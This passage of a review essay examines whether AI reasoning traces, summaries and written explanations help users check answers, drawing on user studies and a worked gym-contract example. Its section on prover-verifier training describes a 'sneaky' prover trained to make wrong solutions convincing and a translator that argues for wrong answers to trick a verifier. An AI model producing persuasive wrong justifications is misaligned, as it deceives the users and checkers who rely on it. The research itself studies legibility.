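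In one case, the model under review claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory when copying it. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the instruction that measures the text and the instructions that copy it all stop at the first null character. The jury already had the information it needed to notice this, so more access to the trace wouldn't have helped.

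Users can fail in the same way, because someone who doesn't know how those instructions work would find the trace's argument at least as convincing as the jury did.

### The case for access

Users, developers and auditors all ask for traces, but for different reasons. Some R1 users found that the trace helped them verify how the model had reached its conclusion. How well a trace lets users do this depends on the task, but they can at least find assumptions in it that the answer leaves out, such as the assumed meaning of "by 10:45" in the scheduling example.

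Developers building products on someone else's model want traces mainly to find out what went wrong. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, programmers complained that the summaries they had requested from o3 were often missing, and one wanted them for debugging. If a travel-booking program picks the wrong flight, its developer needs to know whether the model misread the date or never received the right flights. The developer could often find this out more reliably from a log of the program's inputs and tool calls, but the trace can show where to look first.

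OpenAI and Anthropic also charge developers for the full trace, even when developers can read only a summary or nothing. The companies do return encrypted traces, which developers can't read but their programs can store and send back so that the model can continue from them.

Asimov's Addendum proposes different levels of access for different groups. Companies that use a model in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test whether traces predict bad behaviour, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. This would answer much of the copying objection, since an auditor under contract can read a trace without the company publishing it. One trace is weak evidence about one decision, but an auditor with thousands of traces could look for patterns, such as whether a recruitment model mentions applicants' ages more often when it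 rejects them. Even if the model never mentioned age, age could still have influenced its decisions.

### What readers do with a trace

Chen and colleagues asked nine people aged 21 to 31 how they read traces. All nine were very familiar with reasoning models, and eight said they sometimes or often looked at traces. The researchers then asked them to find and explain the mistakes in a trace. One participant checked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Participants complained about the length and said they couldn't connect conclusions to the steps that supported them. Some checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Less experienced readers are unlikely to manage with the trace alone if even experienced ones have to look elsewhere to check it.

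Bhambri and colleagues found similar complaints on a larger scale. They showed each of 100 people five questions with answers, all accompanied by the same one of the four kinds of text from their training experiment. The first two rows of the table show agreement ratings out of 5, and the last two show workload ratings, where lower is better.

| Statement or measure | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's text |
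|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could understand the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces were the best training material for most of the models but the hardest for people to follow. The paper calls its rating figures medians, but they are probably averages, because whole-number ratings can't have a median such as 4.55. The paper reports significance tests only between the traces and the program's texts, although the gap between traces and summaries is also large.

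Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Their ratings show that people found traces hard work, but not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants were also least likely to call the trace helpful, yet they judged answers about as well with it as with any other text. Writing separate explanations is a reasonable recommendation, but it needs support from tests of how well users judge answers.

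Clearer presentation makes traces less tiring to read. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide R1's traces into phases such as "Initial Solution" and "Iterative Refinement", with a short summary of each. Readers could open a phase to see the original text. The researchers gave 18 people three problems, one with the plain trace, one with the phases shown as expanding boxes and one with the phases shown on a timeline.

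Participants reported a lower workload with the boxes than with the plain trace (12.5 against 20.5 on a 100-point scale) and found the task easier with the timeline. One compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". All but one preferred either the boxes or the timeline, although neither made people significantly faster.

The gains in understanding were less clear. The only significant gain was in estimating what share of the trace the model had spent checking its work. The typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3 with the boxes, but the layouts displayed this share, so participants only had to read it off. When judging whether the model's answer was right, 17 of 18 people were correct with the plain trace, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems, such as finding how many clips someone sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May,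 were too easy to reveal a difference.

The layouts did let people see how repetitive the traces were. On two of the three problems, R1 spent 65% and 88% of its steps checking and refining. Some participants trusted the answer less after seeing so much hesitation, though most said that understanding the process made them more confident. These reactions don't help people much unless the amount of checking is related to whether the answer is right.

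Chen and colleagues built a tool that also marks likely mistakes in a trace. It found 80% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as wrong, but only 31% of its warnings were correct, which is about two false alarms for every real mistake. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it highly, but they didn't do the same tasks with plain text, so we can't tell from their ratings whether it helped them find more mistakes.

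### When the display affects trust

Text presented as "thinking" can change how people see a chatbot even when it played no part in producing the answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had caused them difficult feelings. For five seconds before the reply, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive, and another saw a statement that it would rely on expert knowledge. A third group saw no statement. GPT-4o wrote the statements separately from the advice, and the instructions for the advice were the same for all three groups.

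People who saw the supportive statement rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for people who saw no statement. Competence ratings ranged from 5.19 to 5.58 and did not differ significantly. But people who saw the statement about expertise rated understanding and trust higher than people who saw no statement did (71.6 against 61.7 out of 100). One said it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the chatbot had not consulted any sources.

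Part of the effect may come from the five-second wait, which the group without a statement didn't have. Some participants said the pause made the chatbot seem to be considering their problem carefully. The extra trust didn't come from better advice. The study didn't use real traces or summaries, so it can't show how often those have the same effect. A designer should still be wary of a display that describes the model's good intentions, since it may increase users' trust in the answer and they can't check whether the description is true.

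### What a summary adds and loses

A summary saves reading time and can keep unsafe or unreadable text away from the user. A second model writes the summary, following the instructions it is given. Bhambri and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for fewer than 100 words "highlighting key events and outcomes". They did not ask it to keep doubts or assumptions, and the unhelpful summary in the scheduling example would have satisfied their request.

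A summary can also be longer than the answer and add nothing useful. In OpenAI's guide, a sample request asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long. The summary is about 75 words long and covers the fact that Paris is well known, the possibility of adding some of its "charm", and the decision to be brief, none of which would help a user who doubted that Paris was the capital.

Li and colleagues argue that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In a trace analysed by Chen and colleagues, R1 was answering a question about a baseball player's statistics from 1977. It first gave figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as established facts without having checked them. A summary based on the later passages would present a guess as a fact, with no sign of the earlier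 uncertainty.

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace, but it gives no figure for this. Li and colleagues don't measure the losses they warn about, leaving that to future work. If the developer of a hosted model never releases its trace, outsiders can't compare the trace with the summary, so the developer would have to publish the measurements or let an auditor make them.

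Researchers can run such a test with models whose traces are open, though the results would apply only to the summariser they used. They could collect traces that contain a particular kind of information, such as a doubt about the question, and count how many summaries keep it. They should also count claims in the summaries that have no basis in the traces. Omissions accumulate. If a trace mentions an influence on the answer with probability $t$, and the summary keeps that mention with probability $s$, the user sees it with probability

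$$t \times s$$

In Young's experiments, a keyword search found that 87.5% of traces acknowledged a planted hint. If a summariser kept 60% (an invented figure) of those acknowledgments, about 53% of summaries would include one.

Sometimes no summary arrives. On the programmers' forum, someone who appears to work at OpenAI called missing o3 summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Anthropic's newer models return an empty field by default, and some models skip the trace on simple requests. So a product shouldn't tell users that the model answered "without reasoning" just because the summary is missing.

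### Choosing for a product

For most chatbot users, the full trace is a poor default. It is hard to read, and the few parts relevant to their decision are hard to find. A summary is worth showing if it regularly contains something the user can act on, such as an assumption or an unresolved doubt. If it mostly reports that the model considered the question carefully, the product should leave it out. This can also make the answer appear sooner. Anthropic's API, for example, then skips sending that text, although the price stays the same.

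The answer itself should include anything the user needs in order to check it, because many users will never open a separate panel. A summary in such a panel should be labeled as a summary written by another model. The forum thread about Claude began with a user who assumed the text on the screen was the full trace, and other participants disagreed about whether it was.

People who debug a system or review its decisions have more use for the full trace. If it is available, a product can offer it on request, divided into phases with headings and short summaries that link to the original text. The headings and summaries should look different from that text, since a second model wrote them and may have misdescribed a step. If the model's developer provides only summaries, the company building the product should keep its own record of inputs, tool calls and outputs, because it can't recover those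 from a summary.

A company might also choose a model partly for its visible trace, for instance because a hospital wants its staff to be able to review the trace. That is reasonable only if the staff have time to read the traces and can recognise mistakes in them. If nobody reads the traces, a slightly less accurate model that shows them can easily be the worse choice.

A company should also review its choice, and repeat its tests with users, whenever the model or the summariser changes, because a display that helped users last year may now carry different information under the same label. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, warned that the way Anthropic summarises traces could change, and GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of the model before it.

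## Writing an explanation the user can check

Developers can make answers easier to check through the model's instructions, its training, and the software that finds and displays sources. Researchers have tested several features of checkable explanations on people, but mostly one at a time.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources in the experiment where explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered first and was right on half of the questions. Theta gave its answer alone or added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

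| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers somewhat more than acceptance of wrong ones, but that gap could be due to chance. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0 points, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

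Adding an explanation to the sources led people to accept more wrong answers, undoing most of the reduction achieved by sources alone. It also led them to accept more right answers, so the better choice depends on how often the model is wrong. If these acceptance rates held, people would judge more answers correctly with sources and an explanation than with sources alone whenever fewer than about 43% of answers were wrong. If 5% were wrong, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

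Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. They still went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Each link led to a whole page, and the user had to find the relevant line. Quoting the sentence and linking to its place on the page would leave the user less to do.

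People can also assume that a cited source is where the model got its answer. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. One said a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". In the main experiment that would have been false, because ChatGPT wrote the explanations and the researchers added links from Perplexity, a separate search product, though the links could still help people check the answer. An explanation can avoid this misunderstanding by presenting a source as a place to check the claim, unless the software has a record of the model retrieving it.

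Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, and the three questions may differ from the other nine in many other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

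Still, the Brazil case shows why an explanation should include the figures its conclusion depends on. If the explanation had left out the two populations, nobody could have noticed the mistake from the text. The case also shows a danger in having a second model tidy up explanations, because that model could remove the contradiction but keep the wrong answer, leaving the user with no sign of the mistake.

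An explanation can also make people less likely to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with non-experts, found that people used the underlying evidence to check an AI's verdict in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, which is sensible but doesn't protect them from a wrong explanation that seems fine. Participants also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the experiment withheld their names, so shortening a citation to a bare number hides information people want.

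### Linking every claim to its evidence

If people rarely open links, software could do more of the matching for them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a program that splits both a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into single claims, then matches the two sets. Users can see which claims in the answer have no support in the papers and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

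The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars missions. They edited one text with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers, much as commercial products do. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they changed the text about as much with either interface. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the edited texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary links, which is not a significant difference.

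Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants became more cautious but went on relying on the model. They may be right, but the amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance. Correcting a wrong number can change a single word, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate paragraph changes dozens. The study didn't measure how many errors people fixed, so it doesn't show whether the loss of trust was justified or whether it improved the texts.

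Participants had little time to act on their doubts. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task, the system was slow, and over half mentioned the lack of time. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 against 5.05), and some complained of clutter and of windows that showed only a line or two at a time. One participant made no edits and spent the time asking questions to check the model's responses.

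A complete map of claims and evidence is useful to someone auditing a text, who has time to read it. For an ordinary answer, it makes more sense to attach evidence only to the one or two claims the conclusion depends on. In the Brazil example, those are the two population figures. The remark that Brazil is also the continent's largest country by area doesn't need a source, and leaving the remark out would make the explanation easier to check.

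### Arguments for and against

A model can also give the user arguments on both sides. In the exam experiment described earlier, the two-sided explanation was among the better texts, but the differences were uncertain. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already compared such explanations with the evidence itself. Its 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were based on Wikipedia, and other people had written them to be hard to verify.

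Each of the five groups had 16 people. One group saw only the claim. Another saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw an explanation in which ChatGPT, using the same paragraphs, said whether the claim was true and why. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation shown to the third group.

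ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

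Over all claims, people were about as accurate with the one-sided explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who had no help. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. So a quotation helps with checking only if the user can also see where it came from and what it leaves out.

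Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. At these rates, the two-sided explanation is better only if ChatGPT is wrong more than 40% of the time, assuming both kinds of mistake do equal harm. It is therefore most useful where the model is about as likely to be wrong as right, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

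In 41.8% of cases, people went by which of the two sides seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both sides pointed to the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one, and people adopted that verdict. People may get this clue less often with newer models, which can probably argue more competently for a false claim than the GPT-3.5 version tested in 2023.

Some of the disagreements were over a plain fact. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third for career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's supporting text repeated the error, while the opposing text correctly ranked him fifth. A reader can't settle this by judging which text is better written, but can settle it by checking a ranking. An explanation with two sides should therefore identify the point they disagree on and give the user a way to look it up.

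Si and colleagues conclude that adding the explanation to the paragraphs has no benefit over the paragraphs alone, but with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. Weighting the table's two columns by ChatGPT's accuracy gives about 77% for the combination, slightly more than for any other group. But people shown both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation didn't save them reading. They had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words. A single relevant sentence might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test that.

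When people in the combined group rejected a wrong explanation, they most often relied on the paragraphs (63.5% of cases). People who had only the explanation most often rejected it because it contradicted itself (40.7%), which agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings. In one example, ChatGPT called a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried false, then gave details that showed it was true.

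The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When the evidence was incomplete, people sometimes had to guess. One person found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs about the Bee Gees but still judged it true that the band had toured eleven times. If the available sources don't settle a question, the explanation should state that, because a reader who finds nothing can't tell whether the evidence is missing or they overlooked it.

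### The form of the steps

Some answers have no source to look up. In a calculation or a logical puzzle, the user has to check the steps, and the way the model sets them out may affect how easily they find a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants, whom they recruited in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in each format:

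- a direct answer, with no request for steps;
- plain steps, in response to "let's think step by step";
- majority vote, which samples several solutions and shows one that reached the most common answer, with the level of agreement;
- Plan-and-Solve, which first sets out a plan and then carries it out;
- Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order;
- Buffer of Thoughts, which fills in a general template for that type of problem.

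The researchers then inserted a single error, such as a miscalculation or a false assumption, into some of the texts. Participants had to name the step that contained the error or say there was none. A false alarm means reporting an error in a text that had none.

| Format | Preferred by (of 50) | Inserted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
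| Majority vote | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps did best on both measures. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but people located only 57.1% of the errors in it. Lim and colleagues take this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them check. The mismatch is real but easy to overstate, since Plan-and-Solve won by two votes. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. Participants seem to have known fairly well what helped them find errors, but liked Plan-and-Solve for other reasons.

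Structure alone doesn't explain the results either. Least-to-Most is also highly structured, and people located 90.5% of the errors in it. Perhaps a plan gives people more text to read that doesn't solve any of the problem, while each small problem in Least-to-Most has a result they can check. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

The percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with participants locating 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to produce. The false alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 and 5 of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates for locating errors in these two formats also rest on just six altered texts each, so one conspicuous error could have shifted them. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some altered and some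 not, so they could compare versions, which ordinary users can't do.

We also learn little from the experiment about whether people accept wrong answers, because Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so that they could compare the formats fairly. The texts were short, with about four steps on average, and GPT-5 wrote them for display, so they were not its reasoning traces. The results are a reason to prefer plain steps in a visible explanation, but not to show the trace.

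Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.30 with plain steps and at most 0.37 with any format. If readers can't tell which step matters most, the explanation should identify it.

A model can also write each step so that the user can understand it without the others. In the scheduling example, the step "the review starts at 10:30" would become "the interview ends at 10:30, so the 30-minute review can run from 10:30 to 11:00". In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write solutions to school mathematics problems in this way, with each step stating its goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it relied on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction,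 and the model would continue from it.

Schröppel gave 37 people these solutions and 43 people ordinary step-by-step ones. Everyone judged four solutions, two of them wrong. Only the ratings improved:

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

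The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, but both favour the ordinary steps. The last row covers only participants who recognised at least one wrong solution, who were 13 of the 37 with self-contained steps and 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. The difference between those two proportions also falls just short of statistical significance.

Length is a likely reason, and Schröppel also suggests that it may have offset the benefits. The self-contained solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, partly because of the labels and cross-references and partly because each step repeated what the reader needed to know. A writer could restate the context only for the step that most needs checking.

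### Training for checkability

Instructions can change the form of a model's explanations, but training also affects whether a reader can follow them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to evaluate in limited time. They tried to prevent this by training the model against a checker, an idea Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021.

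The method involves a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes a solution $z$ to a problem $x$, and the verifier gives it a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. The prover works under one of two instructions. In its helpful role, it should write a right solution that convinces the verifier, and in its sneaky role, a wrong one that does so. Ideally the two models would reach a point with two properties:

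- completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is right and $v(x,z)=1$;
- soundness: for every wrong solution that any such prover could write, $v(x,z)=0$.

Training alternates between the two models. The researchers know the right answers, so they train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the current and earlier rounds. Then they train the prover. A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. Making a wrong solution persuasive therefore doesn't increase the helpful prover's reward. The sneaky prover gives the verifier increasingly subtle mistakes to learn from.

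Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of an idealised version of this game has both properties, but real models only approximate it. They then had people with limited time judge the solutions. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although only a small model had checked them during training. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell. The procedure therefore also produces a model that is good at fooling people, which a developer would have to keep away from users.

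What this method trains is the quality of a justification, which Kirchner and colleagues separate from an account of how the model reasoned.

The method also made the model less accurate, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that its accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They tried to avoid this loss by using two models. The solver learns only to get answers right, and the translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the final answer.

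On school mathematics problems, Kim and Lee's solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single model that they trained by a method similar to the earlier one reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of the gap may instead be due to the single model having no chance to work through the problem before writing its solution. They call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than that it report what determined the answer.

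The division also creates a new problem, because the translator has to argue for the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In their proof, Kim and Lee describe the translator in such cases as trying to trick the verifier. The design depends on the verifier to reject the result, so a product that showed users the translation without the verifier's score would give them a clear argument for a wrong answer. With this solver, that would have happened on 43% of the problems.

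Kim and Lee did not run an experiment with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but the results from Lim and colleagues suggest that more structure may not help readers find errors. Both papers used school mathematics problems with known answers, which are much easier than most of what users ask. Training for checkability is still a promising idea, but it needs tests with people and with current models on harder questions.

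### A weak explanation, rewritten

The following example is invented. On 21 September 2026, a user uploads a gym contract and asks whether they can still cancel before it renews. The model answers:

> Yes, you can still cancel. I reviewed your contract carefully, including the length of the term, the renewal clause and the notice period. You are still within the notice window, so you can end your membership without paying for another year.

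The user can't check any of this without reading the contract. The explanation lists topics but gives no dates, and it would read the same if the answer were wrong. A better version would be:

> You can still cancel if the gym receives your written notice by 1 October. The start date is where I am most likely to be wrong, so it is worth checking. I counted your 12 months from 1 November 2025, which page 1 gives as "membership begins", but you signed on 12 October 2025. If the 12 months run from that day, the deadline was 11 September and you have missed it. Clause 7 on page 3 says the contract renews "unless we receive written notice at least 30 days before the term ends". Counting from 1 November, your term ends on 31 October 2026. Clause 9 mentions separate house rules, which I haven't seen and which may say whether the gym accepts notice by email.

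The claim comes first and includes a date, so the user knows what to do even if they stop reading there. The next paragraph identifies the step most likely to be wrong and what would change the answer. It has all the facts needed to check that step, and the rest of the explanation doesn't repeat them. The quotation has a page number, and the user can confirm the deadline with a calendar. The last paragraph states what the model didn't check, so the user won't assume that an email is enough.

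The rewritten version leaves out how the model worked and any general argument for and against. The start date is the only serious reason for doubt, and a list of weaker reasons would distract from it.

The studies above support some parts of this pattern better than others. The evidence for giving sources is fairly good. The contradictions people noticed indirectly support including the figures a conclusion depends on. The recommendation to point out the weakest step is inferred from how poorly readers agreed on which step mattered, and a model may pick the wrong one. If the model had told the user to check the notice period when the real problem was the start date, the user might have felt reassured for no good reason. Developers should therefore test the pattern with users before adopting it.

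The model also shouldn't use this pattern every time. If the contract gave only one date and mentioned no other rules, two sentences would be enough, one stating the deadline and one citing the clause it comes from.

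## When length, fluency and confident tone mislead

Even an explanation as empty as the weak one for the gym contract can make people more confident, because they respond to length, fluency and tone as well as content.

Whether they should become more confident depends on how much more often the text accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

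Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If it writes "I checked this carefully" with 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, an answer with that phrase still has an 80% chance of being right. If it writes "I'm not sure" with 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the odds for an answer with those words fall to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. A page reference might also appear equally often with right and wrong answers, but a reader can look up the page to help check the answer.

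### Empty reasons

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a library photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people who were about to make copies to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

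| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit when they hear anything phrased as a reason, but pay attention to the reason when the favour is larger.

The evidence for this is thin. The groups for small favours had 15 or 16 people each, and 14 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with nine without it. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. Gelman (2024) combined small and large favours in the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* and found that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. He also criticises popular accounts that treat empty reasons as equal to good ones, because the second row of the table contradicts them.

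Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier test with other reasons. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, although they didn't copy the original study exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

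In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty reasons, which they call placebic explanations, in a mock-up nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten were told what the app supposedly calculated and how certain it was. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad and wanted to avoid it unless doing so would affect the result too much.

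| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after the empty explanation than after the real one, though with ten people per group this could be chance. The choice of salad is harder to interpret because the empty explanation did include a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. That claim was relevant to a mother who would accept salad if it made enough difference.

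A similar experiment found no such effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 teenagers using a website that recommended mathematics exercises. Telling them that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation did not significantly increase their trust compared with telling them nothing. A real explanation raised a combined measure of trust compared with either. Ooge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which empty explanations made people think an image recognition system was less accurate.

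These studies show that an empty reason can sometimes work, but not how often it does. Both teams that tested software suggest that future experiments include an empty explanation for comparison. The test protocol described earlier would need a third group for this. If the real explanation does no better than the empty one, its content isn't helping.

### Longer answers and more confident readers

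Language models usually give more substantial explanations than "because the algorithm calculated it". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people judge how likely an answer is to be right. In the study, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

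The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
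| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their chances of being right, but little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers measured the size of such errors by sorting answers into groups $B_m$ according to the estimates people gave, then comparing each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were right:

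$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average estimate}_m-\text{share right}_m\bigr|$$

For GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 percentage points, and it was practically the same whether or not people thought they knew the topic well. Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people may reasonably have expected better.

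In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that varied in stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (0.54) than with the nine-word version (0.57). People saw the same questions at different lengths, so differences in difficulty can't explain the effect on confidence.

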